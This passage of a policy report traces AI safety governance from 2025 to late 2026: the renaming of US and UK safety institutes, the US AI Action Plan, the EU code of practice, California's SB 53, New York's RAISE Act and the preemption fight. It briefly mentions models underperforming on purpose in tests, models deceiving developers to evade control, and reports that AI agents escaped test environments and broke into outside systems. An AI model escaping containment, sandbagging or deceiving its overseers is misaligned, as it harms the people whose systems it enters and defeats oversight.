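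Lutnick accused earlier policymakers of using censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security," and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." It is unclear which standards he meant, since the center had never issued a binding one and Trump had already canceled the reporting duty. Carvão (2025), a senior fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, said the next day that Lutnick was promising to hold AI to national security standards and, almost at the same time, to free companies from them.

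Lutnick changed the center's international work most, from building the network of institutes to defending American companies against other governments' rules. A critic in Tech Policy Press argued that an interest in "capture" had replaced collaboration, but conceded that the old center had also been meant to assert American dominance.

### Two readings of the new names

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, called the American change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name," in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to the tasks that survived, especially the evaluation of domestic and foreign models, as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as compatible. His group added that NIST's work on evaluating advanced AI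 went back to Trump's first term, and that the president's budget proposal would maintain funding for AI research. Carson had been willing to criticize the administration, calling the threatened cuts a "gift to China" in February. But he also wanted Congress to give the center enough money and authority, which gave him a reason to stress continuity.

Carson had responded to the British change with more of a demand than a judgment, saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," as quoted in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

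Carvão's first comment, in June, was mild and acknowledged that the administration remained committed to AI standards. By July he was more critical. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued that the government had replaced a vision of AI policy based on long-term risk and public accountability with one based on speed and competition. They wrote that security is easy to document and measure but may be narrow, while safety also implies a commitment to prevent catastrophic harm. They wanted the center to preserve its long-term safety research, set standards openly and give academics and the public a say.

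Their best evidence was a March document in which OpenAI asked the White House to remake the center as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to government. Lutnick's phrase "primary point of contact" for industry is close to that request. They also analyzed 10,068 public comments on the planned AI policy and found that 41 percent of submissions from large technology companies favored acceleration, while about 94 percent of those from civil society stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety. The comments show what the two groups wanted from federal policy, but not what the center would do.

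The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, worried about the British change for a different reason. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, saw the partnership with the defense laboratory as a turn toward military and security use of frontier models. Khlaaf welcomed the idea of the British institute examining the risks of such use, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear models before they were ready, and wanted evaluation to be insulated from industry partnerships. Kyle's press release had also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the British institute tests, to explore using its AI in public services. A separate government unit had negotiated the agreement, which partly addresses Khlaaf's worry, but the unit and the institute were both part of Kyle's policy of using AI for growth.

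Other British critics cared most that Kyle had dropped the institute's focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the press that he was "deeply concerned" by the change and could not see whether anyone else in government would take up the work, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The Center for Data Innovation, which favors faster adoption of AI, complained in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that Kyle had changed too little. It would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice to one that focused even more on narrow risks. By November, *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, was treating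 the renaming and the refusal to sign in Paris as a single British turn toward American priorities.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The wording of a task list cannot settle the dispute, because an agency can neglect a listed duty or quietly continue unlisted work. The choice of models to test would be better evidence. Carson's case would be stronger if the US center kept examining new American models for biological and cyber abilities before their release, and Carvão's would be stronger if it spent most of its effort on Chinese models and otherwise just helped American companies. Tests for deception or self-copying would be strong evidence of continuity, since nothing in Lutnick's list required them.

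Axios and Carson both treated resources as the real measure of the administration's intentions. Axios noted that the White House had proposed cutting NIST's overall budget, while Carson's group noted that it had proposed protecting AI research. The two proposals were compatible, and staff numbers a year later would show which had affected the center more.

The hardest evidence to get would be how the center responded to a bad result for an American company. Its agreements did not require it to publish, so silence would fit either reading. An outsider would have to see a published finding that embarrassed a developer, or learn that a developer had delayed a release because of such a finding.

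In Britain, it would be useful to compare the subjects Kyle named with the staff assigned to them, especially whether loss of control received as many researchers as crime. Birtwistle's doubt can also be tested simply, by checking whether any government team ever repeated the career-advice experiment on a newer model.

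## July 2025: evaluation in the US AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the US center and gave it six tasks, the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan), a list of about a hundred recommendations to federal agencies. It came out a day after the deadline Trump had set in January. Most of the recommendations deal with subjects such as electricity, chip factories, job training and exports. In AGORA's archive copy of the text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), sixteen of them give the center a role.

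These recommendations have little force of their own. Dean Ball, who did most of the drafting as an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), described the plan in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* as a "should" document with no "shalls." He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that Trump did not sign it and that it is not legally binding. Ball chose steps that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets, so none of the evaluation provisions comes with new money or obliges an AI company to do anything. Only one provision has a schedule, under which the center should host meetings on evaluation at least twice a year. White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying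 Executive Orders* (2025).

### The evaluation provisions

The White House kept the core of the center's old job. The plan recommended that the center test frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers," with help from agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The center would build and update the tests with national security agencies and research institutions. Federal agencies would prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers so that the government could keep doing such work.

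Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" had left open whether tests could cover dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The Action Plan allows this, because it refers to risks that the most powerful systems "may pose" in the near future and to understanding them as they emerge. But it does not define a frontier model, set a score that would count as dangerous, or describe what anyone should do about a model that reached that score.

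The plan gives more detail on foreign models. The center would study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish its evaluations "as appropriate." This is the only testing for which the White House recommended publishing the results. The center would also work with the national security agencies to look for backdoors and other malicious behavior in adversaries' systems that Americans use, especially in critical infrastructure, and to compare the abilities of those systems with those of American ones. It would also help the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and two White House offices gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

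The section titled "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" is mostly about whether AI performs reliably in regulated industries. NIST and the center would write guidelines so that federal agencies could run their own evaluations. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would support research on how to measure AI systems. The Energy Department and NSF would also pay for secure testbeds where AI could be tried out in realistic conditions, in fields such as farming, transportation and health care. The Commerce Department would convene NIST's consortium of outside partners to work on measurement methods. One sentence comes closer to the moderates' idea that test results should have consequences. It states that, over time, regulators "should explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI.

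Under the plan, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would start a program with the center and NSF on interpretability (working out why a model produces a particular output), control (keeping a system under human direction) and adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to make a system fail). Academics would join the center and several departments in a hackathon to test AI systems for weaknesses. The next national AI research plan, led by OSTP, would also prioritize interpretability, control and robustness.

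The AI Action Plan's strictest recommendations concerned biology, but they applied to laboratories rather than AI companies. Building a pathogen from a computer design generally requires made-to-order genetic material, so the plan recommended requiring every institution that receives federal research money to use only suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on voluntary attestation. OSTP would also bring officials and industry together to create a way for suppliers to share data that could expose fraudulent or malicious customers.

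Under the plan, NIST would revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The change resembles the British decision to drop bias from the UK institute's agenda. The revision would not directly affect tests for weapons or cyberattack skills.

### Comparison with Biden's order

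The AI Action Plan praised Trump for rescinding Executive Order 14110, which it described as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime," but it kept most of the order's subject matter.

| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Action Plan (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None; "frontier AI systems," undefined |
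| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; evading human control through deception | The same weapons plus explosives; cyberattack; new security vulnerabilities |
| Who tests | Developers, who report their results to the Commerce Department | The US center, with other agencies and the developers |
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by reporting | No |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

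The biggest difference is that the plan did not restore the reporting duty that had lapsed in January. Officials may not learn much from voluntary sharing. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that, even after working at the White House, he did not know "tremendously more" about the inside of the frontier labs than his interviewer did.

The plan's list of risks to test for also omits deception and the evasion of human control. That concern does appear in the proposed DARPA research on control. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) defines control as keeping AI systems in human hands. That research may eventually produce better tests, but it does not show the government whether a model about to go on sale would deceive its operators.

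### Why the drafters kept testing

The Action Plan justifies testing American models on the grounds that, because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess." On this view, the government tests American models partly to learn what China will soon be able to do. That makes testing a form of intelligence work, which an administration hostile to regulation could support without treating American companies as the problem.

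One weakness of this argument is that it gives officials a reason to know about a dangerous capability but no reason to delay the model that has it. If a company sells a model that can help build a weapon, an adversary may be able to use that model immediately instead of waiting to develop its own.

A second motive was to speed up adoption. Ball said this theme runs through the whole document because he thought the United States was building AI quickly enough but using it too slowly. Agencies and companies are reluctant to rely on a system whose behavior they cannot predict, and the drafters wrote that this is a particular obstacle in defense, where lives are at stake. Ball gave the example of OpenAI's o3, which could detect that he had worked on AI policy at the White House. He had no way of knowing whether that changed its answers. He expected DARPA to invest heavily in the question.

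Conservative politics also helped. Many people on the right worried that AI companies would build left-wing bias into their models, and Ball argued that this worry quickly led them to older questions in AI safety, such as how anyone can know what values a system has. He thought many of them would have dismissed loss of control as "lefty doomer stuff" a year earlier. He also thought it conceivable that companies would one day covertly sabotage the models the Trump administration used, and he wanted to be sure they did not.

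On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers could comply by disclosing information such as their evaluations, according to the House Science Committee. Of the measures in the July package, this order on political bias most clearly linked a company's sales to its models' evaluations.

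Testing already had Republican supporters in Congress. In 2024 the Republican-controlled House Science Committee approved a bill to authorize a center much like the existing one. That December a bipartisan House task force, whose leaders included Representative Obernolte, recommended work on AI evaluation.

Ball had unusual control over the text. He sent each agency only the sections that concerned it, to keep the whole government from commenting on everything, and he settled disagreements himself. He told Statecraft that by late April he had a draft about 75 percent like the final version. That was more than a month before Lutnick renamed the center, so the plan may have included testing before the renaming.

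Dean Ball was not a typical AI safety advocate. He was an early critic of SB 1047, and he later told 80,000 Hours that a superintelligence was fairly unlikely to turn against humanity. He nevertheless saw overlap with Biden's policies as normal, and in The Cognitive Revolution he compared it to both parties using the concept of interest rates when they regulate finance. He was defending his own work as an author, and he has since announced that he is joining OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

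### Reception

Moderates mostly liked the plan, although Ball had expected critics to attack it for putting too much emphasis on risk, for putting too little, and for emphasizing the wrong risks. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and did not vote for Trump, thought it might be the administration's best-received policy on any subject. He singled out its support for evaluation and interpretability, and noted that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had endorsed it.

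In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) listed the national security tests first. He also praised the interpretability research and the efforts to improve evaluation, which he called a science still in its infancy. But he warned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it, and he wanted the government to have the personnel, expertise and legal authority to guard against national security risks. The plan makes a recommendation about personnel and expertise but provides no new legal authority.

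Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was also enthusiastic. It saw "a call for major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan, although the plan did not specify an amount.

Several specialists at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the text in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). Michael Depp called the evaluation of Chinese models for party propaganda a "great first step" and wanted the government to help others release versions of those models with the censorship trained out. Caleb Withers was more cautious about measuring bias in the models that agencies buy, noting that a model can pick up a political slant from its training data without its developer choosing one, and that people disagree about what counts as bias.

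The doubts were mostly about whether the government had the capacity to carry out the plan. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball 2025), Kevin Frazier asked how agencies would find the money and staff for a dozen or two new tasks each. Ball replied that he had adjusted some recommendations to fit agencies' funding and workforce, but conceded that there was "totally execution risk." He left the White House within weeks of the plan's publication, partly because he thought others would be better at implementation. His office then had 25 or 30 people to oversee that work. He also told Statecraft he had learned in government that the parts of an executive order that agencies carry out are those with deadlines, and his own document had almost none.

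By November, CNAS (2025) was warning that voluntary information-sharing between companies and the government already faced hurdles and would probably be insufficient as companies had more to lose by being open. This is a more serious objection than the lack of staff, because a better-funded center would still depend on companies' consent.

The plan omits other parts of the moderates' program. Its drafters did not mention the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul or the international network of institutes, and they did not ask Congress to give the center a statutory basis. Ball did not think company disclosure was enough in exchange for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In *Scaling Laws* he called it "complete insanity" to offer companies preemption and a liability shield in return for publishing documents about their models and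 what they had done about biological risks.

### The record to December 2026

The fullest public audit is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which covers progress up to August 27, 2026. Of the plan's 103 recommendations, agencies had completed 7, partly implemented 54 and begun work on another 9. The remaining 33 could not be verified from public information. Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing a document or announcing a program.

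**The new biosecurity measures have not appeared publicly.** In August 2025 Ball expected a stronger version of the government's 2024 rules on genetic material "pretty soon." A year later the Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement with the enforcement that the White House had recommended, and no new channel for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Some of this work may not be public. The 2024 rules still apply to federally funded life-science research, but they rely on suppliers' attestations, which the drafters had wanted to move beyond.

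In January 2026, the House Science Committee restated the Action Plan's recommendations on DARPA interpretability research and the NIST risk framework but reported no action on either. It did report progress on other items, such as automated laboratories. For the national research plan, it cited only a request for public comment from April 2025, three months before the Action Plan came out.

The government has partly carried out the plan's call to build an AI evaluations ecosystem. NSF has funded testbeds in agriculture, transportation, disaster response and wireless systems, according to the Wilson Center. NIST expanded and renamed its consortium in May 2026.

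The government has partly met its goal of recruiting "leading AI researchers." Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people in Washington think the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has some of the government's best technical staff. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, an early defender of company safety policies. But The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the administration dropped its plan to have a former Anthropic researcher direct the center. If candidates can lose the job because they worked at a frontier company, the government will have trouble hiring the researchers it wants.

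As the plan recommended, the center has published evaluations of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also published a preliminary study of Kimi K3's cyber abilities with the UK institute. The effects of this work are unclear. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure.

National security tests of frontier models are under way. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The total may include tests from before the Action Plan, but it is still the best evidence that the recommendation led to work on American models as well as Chinese ones.

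Transformer's sources also said the center had kept testing frontier models much as it did under Biden, but nobody in the federal government or at the companies had a legal duty to act on what it found. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, gave the government a new way to access models before their release, but companies could still decline to take part.

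## The laws of 2025: European, Californian and New York rules

The Action Plan placed no duties on AI companies, but in 2025 the European Union, California and New York all did. The European rules come closest to the program moderates had wanted, because they require tests and thresholds and bar companies from releasing models with unacceptable risks. California and New York mainly required the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

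### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. It states developers' duties only briefly, so about three weeks earlier the European Commission released a detailed guide to meeting them, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways, and signing is not conclusive proof of it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind it.

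The chapter covers models "with systemic risk," roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. Signatories must assess each one for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model, which the Action Plan's list of tests omits.

A signatory first writes a framework that divides each of the four risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory also sets out the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and compares it with the tiers, adding a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities or the safeguards fail.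 If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, then improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. This procedure is nearly the same as Karnofsky's original if-then commitment, which also included a safety margin.

The testing rules also address several problems evaluators faced in 2024. Testers must be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must use methods that make it harder for a model to underperform on purpose. They must attack the safeguards as well as measure the model's abilities. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time for testing, which for most risks means at least 20 business days.

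Signatories must also have the model tested by qualified outsiders who do not depend on the company financially or answer to its management. A signatory may skip this testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that meets the code's conditions. It may also do so if it searched early for testers, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is realistic, since few organizations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but it leaves the search to a company that may prefer not to find anyone. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft had also named the Commission's AI Office as a possible tester before release. The final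 text gives the office no such role.

By the day of release, the signatory must send the AI Office a report containing all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a detailed justification for going ahead. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The company sets the risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it does not need the office's approval before release. The public sees only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

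### The Commission's first inquiries

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties under the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's first major case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2026, the companies' AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems (a later section covers these incidents). The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only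 that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing the Act's scope in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports that argument somewhat, because signatories agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including its development and their own use of it. But the code only explains how to meet the Act's duties, so it probably cannot extend them to something the Act exempts. If the exemption applies, some of the most dangerous tests would fall outside the strictest testing rules in force anywhere.

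### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and took effect on January 1, 2026. After the veto, an expert group wrote a report for Newsom that emphasized transparency and reporting. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, amended SB 53 to reflect the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

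*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

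California requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what they do when a model reaches one, how they use outside evaluators and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. The state does not set the thresholds or prescribe any test, but a company must follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In 2024, a company could break its own safety promises without penalty. The law's weakness is that a company may rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

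By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators took part, which may be not at all. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All frontier developers, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees responsible for managing it for reporting serious dangers.

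Wiener kept SB 1047's focus on catastrophic harm from the largest models and its requirement for written safety plans. He left out mandatory testing before release, the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and the liability for harm attached to the safety plans. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* called the new approach a strategic shift away from heavy mandates.

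Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 does much the same. It keeps a computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so it would not cover a small company with a dangerous specialized model. The legislators acknowledged in the bill that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that another law might then be necessary. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Newsom may have accepted the narrow coverage the second time because a badly drawn boundary does less damage in a disclosure law than in one that controls releases.

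### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. In her signing memo, reprinted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she called for standardized safety frameworks and for companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

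The amendments brought the act close to California's law. The original covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version drops the cost test and uses California's $500 million revenue threshold to identify large developers. Lawmakers also lowered the penalties, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and private citizens cannot sue under the act.

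New York went further than California by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that will evaluate large developers and can write rules. California's emergency office reviews incident reports but has no general supervisory role. New York's office could become the first American state body able to question a developer's safety claims if it hires people who understand model testing, but otherwise it may only collect documents.

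| | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same two thresholds |
| Testing | Four named risks, before release | Whatever the developer's framework promises | No prescribed tests |
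| Disclosure | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public framework and report on each new model | Public framework and report on each new model |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Not required; developer must disclose their role | Not required |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
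| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties differ even more than the table shows, because the European maximum rises with a company's sales. It is €15 million for a company with $500 million in annual sales, the smallest that most of the state duties would cover, and $300 million for one with $10 billion. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million in both cases.

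### A dangerous capability found before release

Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model above the computing threshold in the California and New York laws, and plans to sell it in both states and the EU. Two weeks before launch, its testers find that the model can give a college-educated novice substantial help with making a dangerous pathogen, though nobody has misused it yet.

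In the European Union, a company that has signed the code must compare the finding with its own biological risk tiers. If the model has reached a tier for which its safeguards are inadequate, the company cannot launch it until it has strengthened them, for instance by filtering biology requests or limiting access to approved users, and assessed the model again. It must also arrange outside tests, because a model with a new dangerous ability cannot count as similarly safe to an earlier one. With 20 business days for the tests, the company will almost certainly miss its launch date. The AI Office receives the results by the time the model goes on sale, and can then ask for more information, demand access or order a recall. A company that has not signed must still comply with the AI Act, but can propose another way of doing so.

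The company might have set its tiers leniently enough that the finding falls below the threshold. The code requires the company to justify its tiers. The Commission could challenge that justification, but probably only after release.

In California, the company's obligations depend on its own framework. If it has promised not to release such a model without certain safeguards, launching anyway would break the law and risk a $1 million penalty. If it has made no such promise, it can go ahead. It could also weaken the promise first, since on a literal reading SB 53 would let it change the framework, launch the model and publish the change up to 30 days later. It must still publish a summary of the biological assessment by launch day, although it may redact details to protect public safety or national security.

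The company does not have to report an alarming score on a biology test as a critical safety incident. That category covers actual harm, such as deaths after a theft of the model's weights, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke such behavior. If the company keeps the model for internal use, the public may learn nothing, but the Office of Emergency Services would get a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from that use.

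**New York.** The company has no obligations to the state before January 1, 2027. From that date, it must publish a report on the model by the time the model launches, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The 72-hour deadline applies to safety incidents, so the test result alone would not trigger it. The new office could ask questions, but the act contains no general power to approve or refuse a release.

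In the EU, California and New York, the company makes the first decision about whether its model is too dangerous to sell. European law sets a procedure for that decision and lets a regulator intervene afterward. The American laws rely on companies' fear of embarrassment and on lawsuits against those that mislead the public or, in California, break their own rules.

### The fight over preemption

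Many Republicans in Washington wanted federal preemption to stop states from regulating AI at all. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November.

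President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, and the department formed it on January 9, 2026. The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws for the task force. The order named only one state law, Colorado's, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted.

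In March 2026 the administration issued a national policy framework with recommendations for Congress. One, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, was that Congress, in consultation with industry, should "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" about national security, but this would not require anyone to test a model.

The administration's main argument against state AI laws is their cost. In the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general warned of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be hardest on startups. The argument has some merit. If a frontier model caused a serious cyberattack that hurt people in Europe, California and New York, its developer could face reporting deadlines of five days, 15 days and 72 hours respectively, with a different definition of a reportable incident in each place. The California legislature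 accepted a version of the argument, since SB 53 bars the state's cities and counties from adopting new rules on the same subject.

The argument that state AI laws burden startups is much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act than against state AI laws in general. Neither law covers a startup that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations. A startup that has trained one but has less than $500 million in annual revenue does not have to publish a safety framework. New York also reduced the differences between state laws by copying most of California's definitions, and both states can accept equivalent federal rules in place of their own incident reporting.

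The privacy group EPIC, which has fought every federal preemption effort since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force that Trump's order created still has to persuade judges that a particular state law is invalid.

The more important disagreement is over what would replace the state laws. A single federal standard makes sense for models that companies sell everywhere, and tests for weapons abilities need classified knowledge that states do not have. But the federal approach was still largely voluntary in mid-2026, so preemption alone would have removed the only American laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Even Dean Ball, who drafted the Action Plan, thought that publishing documents was too little to ask of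 companies in exchange for preemption. Two congressional drafts in 2026 proposed different terms. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate proposal that would combine preemption with a federal power to stop releases.

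### The state laws in December 2026

The Justice Department's best-known case under the new policy is xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's SB24-205, which the department joined in April 2026. The law regulates algorithms used in decisions such as mortgage lending and college admissions, and the case has not involved frontier models. The department argues that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection clause by compelling and authorizing discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That argument would be hard to use against California's SB 53, which does not regulate how models treat different groups of people. A challenge to that law would need another basis, perhaps that it compels companies to speak or burdens interstate commerce.

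SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. A future act of Congress could override both, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. By late September 2026, Congress looked unlikely to pass any major AI measure before the midterm elections (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

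There is little public evidence yet of how SB 53 works in practice. Companies' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027.

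## August 2025 to May 2026: what the US center tested and published

Lutnick's task list and the Action Plan both called for the US center to test models, but neither specified how much of the results would be made public. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the center published three evaluations of specific models, all Chinese. It also tested American models, but the public learned about that work mostly from the companies.

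### The DeepSeek evaluation

On September 30, 2025, the center compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so the center did not need the company's cooperation. It ran the models locally instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. Some were public, and others were private ones the center had built with universities and federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

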